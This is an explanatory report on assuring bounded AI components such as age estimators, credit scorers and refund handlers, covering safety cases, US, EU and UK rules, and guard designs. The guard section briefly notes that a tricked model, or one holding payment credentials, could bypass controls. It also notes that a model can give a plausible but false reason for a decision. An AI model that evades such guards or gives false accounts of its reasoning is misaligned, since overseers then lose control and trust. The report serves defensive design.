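# Safety assurance for bounded AI components in regulated commercial software

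## What a bounded AI component is and what a safety case must show

A bounded AI component does one narrow job within a larger software system, and its designers have settled in advance what goes into it, what comes out of it and what may happen as a result. Supermarkets use such components to estimate a buyer's age, lenders to score loan applications, and online shops to handle refund requests. Most of the surrounding software is ordinary, such as a till, a loan-processing system or a payments ledger. The firm that runs the system has to answer to customers, courts and regulators when something goes wrong. Safety assurance means giving them good reason to believe that the whole system, including the AI component, is safe enough for its job.

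### Five limits

Designers bound a component by setting five limits. They fix its inputs (the data it receives), its outputs (the answers it can give) and its authority (what the rest of the system will do based on its answers). They cap the volume or value of what it handles, to limit the damage from repeated mistakes. They also provide a fallback, usually handing the case to a person, for when the component cannot or should not act. The settings below are typical, and the £50 cap is invented.

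| Limit | Age estimator at a till | Credit-scoring model | Refund handler |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inputs | A camera image of the buyer | Application form and credit record | Customer's message and order record |
| Outputs | Over the age threshold, or not | A probability of default | Approve, decline or refer |
| Authority | Unlocks one sale | Feeds a fixed lending rule | Proposes a refund that other software pays |
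| Volume or value | One basket at a time | Loans up to a set size | £50 a refund, with a daily total |
| Fallback | Staff check the buyer's ID | An underwriter decides | A customer service worker decides |

Ordinary software can enforce most of these limits with checks called guards. For example, a few lines of code can reject any refund above £50, whatever the language model outputs.

An open-ended assistant has few of these limits. The law firm Lewis Silkin, in *Agentic AI and consumer law* (2026), describes AI agents that may break a goal into subtasks, plan the work, fetch live data, make payments and remember past dealings to improve. Such a system can't be tested completely because nobody can list in advance everything it might do.

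The same model can be used in a bounded component or an open-ended assistant. Habli, Hawkins and colleagues (2025), in *The BIG Argument for AI Safety Cases*, define a general-purpose model as one that its developers built without a particular final system in mind, and note that others can then tune it for a specific role. A refund handler is often a very capable general-purpose language model given a narrow job. The design around the model sets the bounds, which can be tighter or looser. A refund handler that can search the whole customer database and write its own emails is much closer to an open-ended assistant.

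### Three examples, and who answers for them

The German supermarket group EDEKA has put age estimators into several stores. At Stuttgart Airport, according to Retail Systems' *EDEKA Jaeger rolls out AI-based age verification at self-checkout*, a shopper who scans alcohol first consents to the check, and then cameras and an algorithm estimate the shopper's age. Staff step in only for shoppers who opt out or whose estimated age is below the limit. Yoti, which supplies the algorithm, says staff interventions fell by 75 percent and a check takes under ten seconds instead of two minutes, according to Biometric Update's *Diebold Nixdorf self-checkout with Yoti age check arrives in Düsseldorf*. These figures measure staff workload and speed, but a safety case would need the share of under-age buyers whom the machine lets through.

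If the estimator takes a 16-year-old for an adult where the limit is 18, a child gets alcohol and the shop has broken its duty not to sell to minors. Business Companion, the trading standards guidance service, warns that the seller can face prosecution and a fine in England and Wales. If the estimator takes a 30-year-old for a minor, the customer has a short wait for a member of staff. That harm is small unless it falls mainly on people of one ethnic group, in which case the shop may have a discrimination problem. The shop remains responsible even if it buys the technology from a supplier. *Digital Proof of Age for Alcohol*, advice on checking age with a phone from the UK convenience-store trade body ACS, likewise reminds retailers that they remain responsible for the lawfulness of every alcohol sale.

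Whether a shop may use an age estimator depends on the country. Business Quarter's *Digital proof-of-age goes live for alcohol sales* (2026) reports that licensed premises in England and Wales have been free to accept a certified digital proof of age on a customer's phone since 15 September 2026. Shops there still may not estimate age from a face for alcohol sales, even as a test, according to *How digital verification services can be used to support alcohol purchases* (2026) from OfDIA, the UK government's digital identity office. That restriction is hard to reconcile with McConvey's *UK police deploy ITL age estimation devices* (2026), which reported six days before OfDIA's statement that Cumbria and Lancashire police were giving age-estimation devices to shops that had failed test purchases.

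A credit-scoring model can also hurt people both by refusing applicants who would have repaid and by approving applicants who cannot repay. The lender loses money on the bad loans, and the mistaken refusals may break the law, because lenders must not discriminate unlawfully and often have to explain their decisions. A model can discriminate without anyone intending it, and the lender is still responsible. Bakkar, Chakraborty and colleagues (2021), in *Software validation and artificial intelligence in finance*, a Bank of England staff paper, point out that a lender may delete postcode from the data and still have occupation, which can carry much of the same information.

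For refunds, the person at risk is a customer whom the system wrongly refuses, such as one with a faulty kettle. UK law gives that customer rights that no shop policy can remove, and gives separate rights to people who bought at a distance and changed their mind. *Complying with consumer law when using AI agents* (2026), from the UK's consumer regulator, the CMA, states that a business is responsible for an AI agent as it is for an employee, even if another company designed or supplies the agent. Fines can reach 10 percent of worldwide turnover. The regulator gives the example of an agent that sometimes fails to apply the shop's extended returns period. An employee who made this mistake would affect only the customers they served, but the software may repeat it with every customer. Refunds that nobody was owed cost the shop money.

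### Four kinds of checking

People in this field use "verification", "validation", "monitoring" and "audit" for different jobs, and different people do them.

Verification means checking that a system meets its written specification. Developers and testers do it, mostly before launch. If the specification allows returns within 14 days, they check that the refund handler accepts a return on day 14 and rejects one on day 15.

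Validation means checking that the system is fit for its real purpose, which includes asking whether the specification was right. If the shop's website promises 30 days, for example, the refund handler would pass verification but fail validation. This work needs people who know the business and the law. Banks give it to a team independent of the builders, and "validation" in a bank usually means that team's review. The review is part of model risk management, the practice of listing, testing, approving and monitoring any model whose errors could cause losses or unlawful decisions. Machine-learning engineers also use "validation data" to mean the portion of data they use to tune a model's settings, so a supplier that says it has "validated" a model could mean any of these things.

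Whoever operates the system is responsible for monitoring it from launch. Customers and products change and fraudsters adapt, so a test result from March may be misleading by October, a problem engineers call drift. The CMA advises that someone with appropriate experience should regularly read the exchanges between a refund agent and customers. Bakkar and colleagues suggest that developers state the range of inputs within which a model is reliable, so that live software can flag anything outside it and an expert can overrule the model.

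An audit is an examination against stated criteria, by someone other than the builder, that ends in a report. What an audit can show depends on those criteria. For example, independent auditors regularly examine every digital identity service on the UK government's register against a government framework for such services. But OfDIA warns shops that registration does not mean a service complies with alcohol licensing conditions, so the shop still has to satisfy itself that it does.

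### The safety case

A safety case is a structured argument, with the results of all this checking as evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use in a stated setting. Because the argument is specific to its setting, one made for a till in Stuttgart does not transfer to a till in Lancashire, where the customers, the lighting and the law are different.

Safety cases come from industries where failures kill people. Habli and colleagues trace them to 1965, when the UK nuclear industry adopted them in response to the Windscale reactor fire of 1957. Until then, regulators had largely told operators what to do. Under the new approach, regulators set goals and operators had to show how they met them. The reasoning was that operators understood their own plants best and that detailed rules would lag behind the technology. The second reason applies at least as well to AI. Offshore oil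 adopted safety cases after the Piper Alpha explosion of 1988, the railways after the King's Cross fire and the Clapham derailment, and high-rise housing, most recently, after the Grenfell Tower fire killed 72 people in 2017.

Every safety case has three parts: a claim, evidence (tests, proofs and records), and an argument that explains why the evidence supports the claim. Firms tend to be good at collecting evidence but much worse at writing down the argument. The case also needs a reader. In *Ethical Assurance*, Burr and Leslie (2021) define assurance as giving another party confidence that a claim about a system is warranted, and they expect that party to look for gaps. A reason to doubt a claim or a step of the argument is called a defeater, and whoever writes the case must either answer it or admit it.

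Engineers usually draw the argument in Goal Structuring Notation, which researchers at the University of York devised in the early 1990s, drawing on the philosopher Stephen Toulmin's work on how people argue. The Safety-Critical Systems Club, a UK community company, publishes the rules in SCSC's *Goal Structuring Notation Community Standard* (2021). Claims are "goals" and go in rectangles. A "strategy", in a parallelogram, describes how smaller goals support a bigger one. A "solution", in a circle, points to a piece of evidence. For the age estimator, with invented figures, three lines of such a diagram might read:

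- **Goal:** At this store's self-checkouts, the age estimator approves fewer than 1 in 100 under-age buyers of alcohol.
- **Strategy:** Argue separately for each age from 13 to 17, since mistakes are likeliest just under the limit.
- **Solution:** Report of a test on volunteers of known age, using the store's own cameras.

A full diagram would have more goals between the second line and the third, one for each age, because the standard does not let a strategy rest directly on evidence. It would also show the context (this store, these cameras, a limit of 18) and the assumptions, such as that no teenager holds an adult's photograph up to the lens. An assumption in this notation is a statement the author has deliberately left unsupported, so a sceptical reviewer might well start with the assumptions. The notation is valuable mainly because it makes an argument easier to attack, and SCSC acknowledges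 that using it does not make the argument true.

### Is "safety" the right word?

Safety in a shop or a bank mostly concerns financial loss, unlawful treatment and alcohol sales to children, whereas in a nuclear plant it concerns deaths and injuries. Some engineers would rather use the word only for deaths and injuries.

There are decent reasons to extend the safety case beyond safety. Burr and Leslie extend the method to fairness, accountability and explainability. *A Principles-Based Ethics Assurance Argument Pattern for AI and Autonomous Systems* (Porter, Habli and colleagues, 2022) proposes a single argument about whether the use of a system is ethically acceptable overall. Part of the case for this is practical, since existing tools mostly handle ethical requirements one at a time and leave nobody responsible for weighing one against another. A supermarket that raises its age estimator's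 threshold will sell less alcohol to minors and send more 20-year-olds to wait for staff, and somebody should have to defend that trade-off in writing. Commercial failures can also be large. Bakkar and colleagues recall one that involved no AI, a UK bank's botched software upgrade in 2012, which disrupted service for about 6.5 million customers, some of whom could not get cash while abroad.

On the other side, the word carries the prestige of nuclear engineering, which a refund system may not have earned. Habli and colleagues acknowledge that the evidence that safety cases work is thin even in the industries they come from. "Acceptable" is also harder to define here than in engineering, where a tolerable accident rate can be specified. Porter and colleagues call a use ethically acceptable if none of the people it affects could reasonably object to it, and no instrument can measure that. There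 is also a legal objection. A safety case defends some remaining level of risk, but a shop that sells beer to a child has made an unlawful sale however rarely it happens. This objection is weaker than it looks for alcohol, because Business Companion tells sellers to keep systems that will serve as a legal defence, so precautions do count. It has more force for discrimination, where a low average error rate does little for an applicant whom the lender has wronged.

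The wider use of "safety case" seems defensible, provided the top claim names the harm. A regulator can check the claim "the estimator approves fewer than 1 in 100 under-age buyers" but not "the estimator is safe". Anyone who dislikes the word "safety" here can say "assurance case", the general term for an argument of this kind about any property of a system.

### Why ordinary software testing does not carry over

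In October 2021, Bakkar and colleagues explained why financial firms could not simply test AI components the way they had tested other software for decades. Their primer gives their own views, not Bank of England policy. It deals mainly with models such as decision trees and neural networks and predates the use of language models in customer service, so its examples are more dated than its explanation of the problem.

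Conventional testing starts from requirements. Engineers write down what the system must do, then refine that into more detailed requirements until each piece of code has a list of inputs it must accept and outputs it must produce. Unit tests check that each piece conforms to its list and rejects inputs that aren't on it. Integration tests check that the pieces work together. Software that passes is verified only for the cases in the specification.

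The primer's example is a credit score. In the conventional version, the software collects the applicant's details, calculates a probability of default using a formula that someone chose in advance, and converts the result into a score. A tester can run the formula on past customers, change one input slightly to see how much the result changes, and check that an obviously bad applicant gets a bad score. In the machine-learning version, a program derives the formula from past loans, perhaps as hundreds of decision trees whose answers it averages. The top-level requirement to predict who will default remains, but there are no longer detailed requirements beneath it for a tester to test against.

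The remaining option is to measure how well the model does on a sample of past cases. That sample often closely resembles the training data, so an unusual kind of applicant may be missing from both. Bakkar and colleagues also found that firms had no common pass mark. For instance, firms were inconsistent about the minimum share of bad borrowers a model should catch, although regulators had given some guidance on credit risk. A model can also pass by relying on the wrong feature. For example, a cat detector may have learned to detect couches instead of cats if every photograph of a cat in the data includes a couch.

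It is also hard to work out what went wrong. The primer sorts software risk into three kinds: model risk (the method or its assumptions are wrong), technology risk (the code or hardware does not work as intended) and data risk (the inputs are incorrect, incomplete, biased or corrupt). Regulators usually treated these separately, and with conventional software an investigator can often trace a bad result to one faulty part. In a learned component, the three are harder to separate. A skewed set of past loans is a data fault, but training on it produces a bad formula, which is a model fault. Hardware can also affect the result, since the same training job run twice on parallel processors may produce two different models. Changing one input can alter the weight of all the others, so even a small repair may require a full retest.

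Bakkar and colleagues went a bit too far in concluding that the three risks had become impossible to separate. A lender that keeps old versions of its data, code and models can rerun them and often narrow down the cause, and the primer's own checklist asks firms to document how the three risks depend on each other. But the risks are still connected, so a data team, a modelling team and an IT team cannot each approve their own share and call the result tested.

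The primer's remedies were sensible but partial. A firm could run the new model alongside the old system for a long period, without letting it decide anything, and compare the two. It could keep people making some of the same decisions on a smaller scale, name someone accountable for handing decisions to the AI, and consider whether existing software needed retesting once the AI component was added. None of these steps supplies the missing specification, and a language model is even harder to specify because customers can complain about a kettle in so many ways. The limits around the model are much easier to specify. A firm can write down that no refund may exceed £50, and engineers can then test, and sometimes prove, that the payment software enforces that limit.

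## What regulators ask firms to demonstrate

Most of the rules that apply to bounded AI components predate them. Bank supervisors asked lenders to justify their models long before language models arrived. Since the 1970s, US credit law has required lenders to give reasons for refusals, and consumer law covers a refund whether a clerk or a language model handles it. The European Union's AI Act is the main exception. Anyone preparing a safety case needs to know which claims each rule requires the firm to support, what evidence is sufficient, and who will check it.

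The rules also differ in force. A statute such as the AI Act is binding, and authorities can fine firms that break it. Much of banking supervision relies instead on guidance, which examiners use to decide what to look for when they inspect a bank's records and controls. Banks can therefore use the same guidance to learn what examiners will look for.

### American guidance on bank models

From 2011 to 2026, the main American guidance on bank models was SR 11-7, which the Federal Reserve wrote with the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks. Its central idea was "effective challenge", which meant that people who had not built a model, but had the knowledge and standing to object, should question its assumptions and get it changed where necessary.

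On 17 April 2026 the two agencies and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC) replaced it. The Federal Reserve issued the new guidance as SR 26-2, and the OCC issued it to national banks with Bulletin 2026-13, *Model Risk Management* (2026). The bulletin also withdrew the OCC's 1997 guidance on examining credit-scoring models.

A bank that follows the agencies' guidance can show that a model's design suits its purpose, that its estimates match later outcomes, and that someone monitors the model and is accountable for it. The evidence consists of development and test records, a validation report, and monitoring results. The agencies extend these expectations to models that a bank buys from a vendor. The bank's own validators check the model first, and then examiners check the bank.

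The scope has changed. The agencies now define a model as a complex quantitative method, system or approach that uses statistical, economic or financial theories to turn input data into quantitative estimates. This is narrower than the definition in SR 11-7, which did not include the word "complex". It excludes simple arithmetic, such as a sum in a spreadsheet, and deterministic, rule-based software with no statistical, economic or financial theory behind it. The agencies also left out generative AI, which produces text or images, and agentic AI, which takes actions, because they consider both novel and quickly changing.

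A credit-scoring model built from decision trees meets this definition. The guidance covers neither part of a bank's version of the refund handler, a design that many engineers would consider the careful way to use a language model. The language model, which reads complaints about card payments and proposes credits, is outside the guidance because it is generative. The guard that caps each credit at $50 is outside because it is a fixed rule.

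The agencies expect the guidance to matter most to banks with more than $30 billion in total assets, though a smaller bank may need it if its models are numerous and complex or if its business goes beyond ordinary community banking. They also state that non-compliance with the guidance will not result in supervisory criticism, but a bank's scoring model must still comply with lending law.

In April, the agencies said they planned to issue a request for information "in the near future" on banks' use of AI, including generative and agentic AI. PYMNTS's *Bank Regulators Probe Industry Use of AI* (2026) still quoted this as a plan in mid-June, and it is unclear whether the agencies have published the request since.

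PYMNTS, citing a Reuters report, said that supervisors from the OCC and the Federal Reserve were questioning banks about AI during routine examinations. The supervisors asked whether an AI system could reach or infer data beyond its authorised limits, whether the bank could shut it down, and whether vendors and their subcontractors met the bank's own governance and security standards. Their stated aim was only to learn how banks use AI. A bank with a well-bounded component would find the questions about data access and shutdown much easier to answer.

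### The OCC's framework for examiners

On 4 November 2026, the OCC gave examiners their own written guidance in *Super Intelligence* (2026). Citing a recent executive order, the OCC uses "Super Intelligence" for the technologies that US law previously called artificial intelligence, together with their promise and potential. The term includes, for example, a set of decision trees that scores car loans. The OCC discloses that it prepared the framework with the help of AI and that a human reviewed, edited and approved it.

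The framework deals mainly with generative and agentic systems, since Bulletin 2026-13 still applies to the rest. The OCC groups its sixteen components into six "pillars", and human oversight and cybersecurity each appear under two. The examples of evidence below draw partly on a summary by the law firm Morrison Foerster, *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026).

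| Pillar | Components | What a bank might show an examiner |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Defined purpose and permitted use | A record of what the system may do, which data it may reach, who may start it and when a person must step in |
| Risk | Risk classification and criticality assessment | An assessment of each use before launch and after any major change |
| Control | Human oversight; model risk management; data governance; privacy; compliance; cybersecurity | Approval steps, records of where data came from, and limits on an agent's permissions |
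| Oversight | Governance and accountability; human oversight; performance monitoring; reporting and transparency | A named owner, a full inventory, and monitoring that can catch rare but serious errors |
| Resilience | Operational resilience; cybersecurity | Tests of suspending the system and carrying on without it |
| Assurance | Testing; documentation and auditability; third-party and vendor risk; internal audit and independent challenge | Evidence that the other controls still work |

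The first row nearly matches the list of limits that defines a bounded component, so a bank that has written down those limits has already done most of the work for that row.

Morrison Foerster distinguishes two kinds of human oversight. With a human in the loop, a person reviews and approves each output before anyone uses it. With a human on the loop, the system acts by itself while being watched by a person who has the authority and practical ability to intervene. The second arrangement is cheaper but harder to defend. A bank that relies on it should be able to show that the person watching could stop a bad payment before the money left.

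The OCC's approach to ranking risk is probably the most useful part of the framework. A bank may classify a use by its potential consequences, how much agency it gives the system and how closely people oversee it, rather than by how sophisticated the technology is. For example, the OCC says a simple rules-based agent with authority to start transactions could present more risk than a sophisticated model that only helps staff with internal drafting.

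Under this approach, a $50 cap and a daily limit should lower a refund handler's risk tier, however powerful its language model is. That gives banks a reason to bound their components tightly. A component's technical character still plays some part, as Morrison Foerster lists explainability among the factors a bank might consider, alongside reversibility, customer impact and the scope of the system's permissions. The OCC offers its method for setting tiers as an illustration, so two banks could reasonably rank the same component differently.

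The framework does not bind banks. The OCC does not expect them to measure themselves against it, according to *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Examiners' Review of Super Intelligence Use* (Newsroom America, 2026). It will probably still influence them a good deal, since a bank that knows an examiner may ask about a shutdown test has an obvious reason to run one. Banks also typically comply closely with guidance of this kind, according to *US bank regulator issues first-ever AI guidance for examiners* (Schroeder, Reuters, 2026).

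It is less certain how hard examiners will press firms. In August 2026 the OCC and the FDIC adopted new standards for criticising banks, according to Law360's *OCC, FDIC Raise Bar For Examiners To Criticize Banks*. The agencies said the standards would direct examiners towards material financial risks and away from concerns about process and documentation. This matters for assurance because a missing validation report is only a documentation problem until the model causes damage. In October the senior Democrat on the Senate Banking Committee urged regulators to scrap the standards, warning that they could obstruct oversight of AI risks, according to Law360's *Feds Urged To Nix Bank Examiner Limits Over AI Cyber Risks*.

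### Reasons for refusing credit

Under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, a US lender that refuses someone credit must be able to say why, whatever technology it used. Regulation B, a federal rule, supplies the detail.

The lender generally has 30 days from receiving a completed application to notify the applicant. It must either give its reasons or tell the applicant how to ask for them. The reasons must be specific and must be the principal ones. Telling applicants that they missed the qualifying score or fell short of internal policy is not enough. Under the rule's official commentary, the reasons must also accurately describe the factors the lender considered, even if an applicant would struggle to see why one of them matters. According to the commentary, a list of more than four reasons is unlikely to help the applicant.

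A traditional scorecard awards points for each factor and adds them up, so a lender can find the reasons for a denial by arithmetic. One method the commentary allows is to compare the applicant's points on each factor with the average for people who only just passed. Suppose an applicant gets 40 points for income, 15 for length of credit history and 20 for recent payments, and people who only just passed averaged 42, 35 and 28. The shortfalls are 2, 20 and 8, so the lender would give the short credit history as the first reason and the recent payments as the second.

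A model that averages hundreds of decision trees does not assign points to each input that a lender could compare. Lenders can instead run a second calculation that divides the gap between the applicant's score and a reference score among the inputs. The result depends on the choice of reference score and on how the method treats correlated inputs, such as income and occupation, so two respectable methods can produce different reasons for the same refusal.

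The lender must therefore also show that its method identifies the factors that actually lowered the score. The model's accuracy in predicting defaults is not evidence of this. A language model's own explanation of why it declined an applicant would be especially weak evidence, because the model can write a plausible reason that had no influence on the result.

The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), which writes Regulation B, announced in 2022 that lenders could not use an algorithm's complexity as an excuse. The duty comes from the Act and the regulation, so it does not depend on that announcement. Federal agencies enforce it, and applicants can also sue for their actual losses and punitive damages of up to $10,000 in an individual case.

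The 2026 amendments to Regulation B concern discrimination, not the duty to give reasons. They follow a November 2025 CFPB proposal to remove the "effects test", narrow the ban on discouraging people from applying, and restrict special credit programmes for disadvantaged groups. Under the effects test, a lender could break the law by using a neutral-looking model that refused one group far more often than another. The lender could defend itself by showing that the model met a legitimate business need and that no less harmful method could reasonably do so.

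Without the test, Regulation B no longer requires that showing. A lender would still be unwise to stop measuring refusal rates by group, because deliberate discrimination remains unlawful and unexplained differences can be a sign of it. In 2015 the Supreme Court also accepted claims based on discriminatory effects under the Fair Housing Act, which covers mortgages. State civil-rights laws also apply to decisions that lenders make with AI.

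### Do the American rules leave a gap?

The Conference of State Bank Supervisors, the umbrella body for state supervisors, released a guide for examiners on 16 September 2026, seven weeks before the OCC issued its own. According to the announcement, which Targeted News Service carried, the guide helps state examiners assess AI at state-chartered banks and state-licensed nonbank financial firms. Pape (2026), in *State bank examiners get a playbook for inspecting AI*, reported that it gives examiners questions, documents and risk tiers to use, and that state agencies supervise about 79 percent of US banks. That percentage is a share of the number of banks rather than of their assets, and the OCC supervises most of the very largest banks.

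The state guide covers generative AI, which federal model-risk guidance leaves out. *State Regulators Give Banks an AI Exam Playbook as Federal Gap Persists* (PYMNTS, 2026) calls that omission a gap in its headline, and some state officials want it closed by statute. Federal agencies had spent the year excluding agentic AI from their guidance, but state attorneys general wanted Congress to move in the opposite direction (Pape, 2026, *AGs warn Congress that AI threatens the financial system*).

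This is arguably a gap, because generative systems are the hardest to test and the agencies declined to describe good testing for them. SR 26-2 does not specify, for example, how many trial conversations a bank should run before launching a complaints handler. The November framework raises many of the right questions, but the OCC explicitly said that the framework sets no expectations for banks.

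Others think the existing tools are enough. Harker (2026), in *Bank examiners already have a good template for regulating AI*, argues that examiners already have tools to make sure these systems operate safely. The Consumer Bankers Association, a trade group, called the federal legal framework "well-positioned to accommodate AI" in a letter to the White House science office (CBA, 2025). The Government Accountability Office, which audits the federal government, found in May 2025 that financial regulators mostly oversaw AI through existing laws, guidance and risk-based examinations. Campbell (2026), in *Bowman*, reported that Michelle Bowman, the Federal Reserve's vice chair for supervision, favoured lighter oversight for low-risk uses.

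The trade group's letter predates the April exclusion, so it is weak support for the exclusion. In the letter, the group also called it imperative that banks and examiners clearly and consistently understand what regulators expect, which is roughly what the critics want.

Existing law covers the outcomes, so a bank is liable if its language model refuses loans unlawfully, and nobody at the agencies has suggested otherwise. But there is no agreed federal account of what evidence a bank should be able to show before harm occurs. A large bank with an experienced validation team can work that out by adapting the older principles, but a small lender that buys its system from a vendor will find it much harder.

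### The European Union's AI Act

The AI Act sorts systems by their use and reserves its most detailed duties for a list of "high-risk" uses. The two financial uses on the list are judging individuals' creditworthiness or setting their credit scores, and assessing risk and setting prices for individuals in life and health insurance. The list does not include scoring a company for a loan or pricing car insurance.

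The Act's credit entry excludes AI that detects financial fraud, so the Act does not treat a fraud detector as high-risk, even though wrongly freezing a customer's account can do more immediate harm than refusing a loan. The OCC's approach starts from the consequences, so a bank could well put the same detector in a high tier.

Some components are exempt from the high-risk category even in a listed use, if they do only a narrow procedural task or preparatory work for someone else's assessment. Software that copies figures from payslips into a loan application might qualify, provided its maker documents why. The exemption does not cover any system that profiles people, which includes credit scoring systems.

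Refund handlers are not on the list, but since August 2026 their makers have had to ensure that customers know they are dealing with AI, unless it is obvious. Age estimators like EDEKA's may be on the list. It includes systems that use biometric data to sort people by "sensitive or protected" characteristics, and the text does not make clear whether age is one of them.

Most of the Act's obligations for a high-risk system apply to the provider, the company that develops it. The provider must run a risk management process throughout the system's life, use suitable data, and achieve an "appropriate" level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. The Act sets no figures for these levels, so the provider has to choose and justify its own measures.

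A high-risk system must log events automatically so that people can trace how it behaved. The provider and the firm using the system must keep the logs under their control for at least six months, and the provider must keep the technical documentation for ten years. Many borrowers who default do so after more than six months, so a lender that wants to compare predictions with outcomes has to keep its records for longer than the minimum.

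The provider must design the system so that the people overseeing it can understand its limits, interpret its output, notice their own tendency to trust it too much, overrule it and stop it. The firm using the system must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. Firms can easily produce a stop button and a training certificate as evidence, but they need an experiment to find out whether the overseers catch mistakes.

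The provider of a credit or insurance system itself assesses the system against the Act, signs a declaration of conformity and registers the system in an EU database. No outside body has to approve the system before sale. National authorities can then demand the documents. For banks, the authority will normally be their financial supervisor. Fines for breaching the high-risk duties can reach €15 million or 3 percent of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

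A lender or insurer that uses one of these systems must also assess its effect on people's fundamental rights before first using it. The assessment must identify who might be harmed, how people will oversee the system and what the firm will do if things go wrong, including how it will handle complaints. Someone who receives a significant adverse decision can demand a clear explanation of the system's role and the main elements of the decision. This requirement is less precise than Regulation B, which requires lenders to disclose the actual factors behind a decision.

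The high-risk duties do not apply yet. They were due to start on 2 August 2026, but the technical standards that would have helped firms comply were late, and the 2026 amendments moved the date for credit and insurance systems to 2 December 2027. A system on the market before then is subject to the duties only if its design later changes significantly, so a lender could use an old scoring model for years without having to meet them.

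The EU's revised Consumer Credit Directive requires national laws to give consumers three rights, from 20 November 2026, when a lender assesses them by automated processing. They can ask for a human to intervene, for an explanation of the assessment, and for a review of the decision.

### Britain

Britain has no equivalent of the AI Act. For banks, the nearest text is SS1/23, a statement of model risk principles from the Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), the part of the Bank of England that supervises banks. Since May 2024 it has applied to banks permitted to use their own models to calculate their capital requirements, which are mostly larger banks.

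Under the five principles set by the UK's Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), banks should identify and classify their models, govern them from board level, develop and use them soundly, have them validated independently, and have remedies ready for models that perform badly. A named senior manager must take overall responsibility. The evidence includes an inventory, documentation for each model, validation reports, and a self-assessment against the principles. Validators inside the bank do the first check, and PRA supervisors do the second.

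SS1/23 has a broader scope than the new American guidance. The PRA's definition of a model allows qualitative outputs, so it can cover a language model that sorts complaints. The PRA also tells banks to consider applying the relevant controls to complex rule-based methods that materially affect decisions. The same regime could therefore cover both a British bank's language model and an elaborate set of guards around it.

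The PRA and the OCC also rank risk differently. Under the PRA's SS1/23, a bank classifies a model by its materiality and complexity, so a model can move up a tier just because it is hard to understand. The OCC gives technical sophistication less weight. Its approach seems better for estimating how much harm a component could do, since that depends mostly on what the component has authority to do. Complexity is a better guide to how hard it will be to get convincing evidence. A bank deciding how much testing to pay for needs to consider both the potential harm and the difficulty of getting evidence.

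Other British law covers some of what the PRA leaves out. Under data protection law, people can contest a significant decision that a fully automated system makes about them and have a human review it. The CMA's guidance on AI agents is the most direct text of 2026 for shops.

The Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which regulates how financial firms treat their customers, has preferred to apply its existing rules to AI. In January 2026, the House of Commons Treasury Committee criticised this as a wait-and-see approach. It asked the FCA to publish practical guidance by the end of the year on how consumer protection rules apply to AI and on what senior managers must do to meet their responsibilities.

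### How near the rules come to a safety case

None of these regimes requires an explicit safety case, but several require documents that could form part of one.

| Regime | Binding on the firm? | Who checks | Nearest document to a safety case |
|---|---|---|---|
| US model guidance, 2026 | No | The bank's validators, then examiners | Validation report |
| OCC examiner framework | No | OCC examiners | Record of purpose and permitted use, with test results |
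| Regulation B | Yes | Federal agencies and courts | Statement of reasons for a single refusal |
| EU AI Act | Yes, from December 2027 for credit and insurance | The provider, then a national authority | Technical documentation and the rights assessment |
| SS1/23 | A supervisory expectation | The bank's validators, then the PRA | Validation report and self-assessment |

The AI Act's technical documentation comes closest to a safety case. It has to cover the system's intended purpose, design, data, choice of performance measures, test reports, risk management process and arrangements for human oversight, in enough detail for an authority to judge whether the system complies. The documentation would contain most of the evidence for a safety case, but it might lack the argument, because a provider can complete every required heading without explaining why the test results justify using the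 system on the particular applicants it will assess.

The provider assesses its own credit system, so nobody outside the company has to look for defeaters before launch, when a sceptical reader of the file would be most useful. The British and American banking texts are stronger on this, because a validator's job is to look for them. But a validation report usually concerns the model, and a customer's treatment depends just as much on the cut-off score, the guard and the member of staff who handles referred cases.

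A lender could make up for both weaknesses with one argument about the whole system. The main claim might be that the system keeps losses within set limits, treats applicants lawfully and gives true reasons for refusals. The EU file and the validation report would support parts of that claim. The reasons for refusal would need a separate test, in which the lender changes the factors named in a sample of refusal letters and checks whether the scores rise.

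## Limits built around the component, and what can be proved about them

A shop or a lender can make its safety case much easier to write by putting a guard between the AI component and everything it could affect. A guard can be short enough for an engineer to read in full. If it blocks every action outside the firm's written rules, those rules hold however badly the model behaves, so most of the safety case can rest on the guard.

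Engineers have traditionally assured critical systems by understanding almost completely how they work. In *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective*, Bloomfield and Rushby (2024) consider this infeasible for learned models, so they prefer to trust the model as little as possible and focus on assuring simpler parts around it. The alternative is to gather evidence about the model itself. They see a spectrum between the two approaches and expect many systems to need some of each.

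### From proposal to payment

A guarded component works in five steps.

1. The AI component proposes an action in a fixed format, such as an order number, an amount and a reason code.
2. The guard looks up the facts it needs in the firm's own records and applies the rules.
3. If the proposal satisfies every rule, the guard passes it to the software that acts on it. Otherwise the guard blocks it.
4. The guard records the proposal, the facts it used, the version of the rules and the result, in a log that the component cannot edit.
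5. A blocked proposal goes to the fallback, usually a member of staff.

The design depends on the component having no route to the payment system except through the guard. If the language model holds a password that lets it issue refunds directly, it can bypass the guard.

### The refund guard

Suppose the shop's refund handler may pay up to £50 at a time and make up to 200 refunds a day. The guard passes a refund only if:

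- the order exists and belongs to this customer
- the refund, added to any earlier refunds on the order, is no more than the price paid
- the return window, 30 days from delivery, is still open
- the refund is £50 or less
- the handler has made fewer than 200 refunds today.

The shop can lose at most 200 × £50, or £10,000, a day through wrong refunds that the guard permits. This limit holds even if a customer tricks the language model or the supplier replaces the model with a worse one overnight. Nobody has to test the model to establish this. But the limit is daily, so a fault that goes unnoticed for ten days could cost £100,000.

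Small mistakes in the guard can break the limit. If two requests arrive at the same time when the count is 199, both may pass, so the guard has to check and update the count in one indivisible step. If the payment software retries after a lost connection, it may pay the same refund twice, unless each refund carries a number that the software accepts only once. Even rules that are correct as written can leave gaps. A customer who wants £90 back for a coffee machine could get it as two refunds of £45, and both would satisfy every rule on the list.

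The guard cannot establish that a given refund is deserved.

| Proposed refund | Guard | Is it deserved? |
|---|---|---|
| £38 for a kettle delivered 10 days ago that never worked | Passes | Yes |
| £38 for the same kettle, which the customer dropped | Passes | No |
| £380 for a laptop that arrived damaged | Blocks | Yes |
| £38 for a kettle delivered six weeks ago that failed again after a repair | Blocks | Yes |

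The last customer usually has a legal right to a refund, so a block has to mean "ask a person" and not "refuse".

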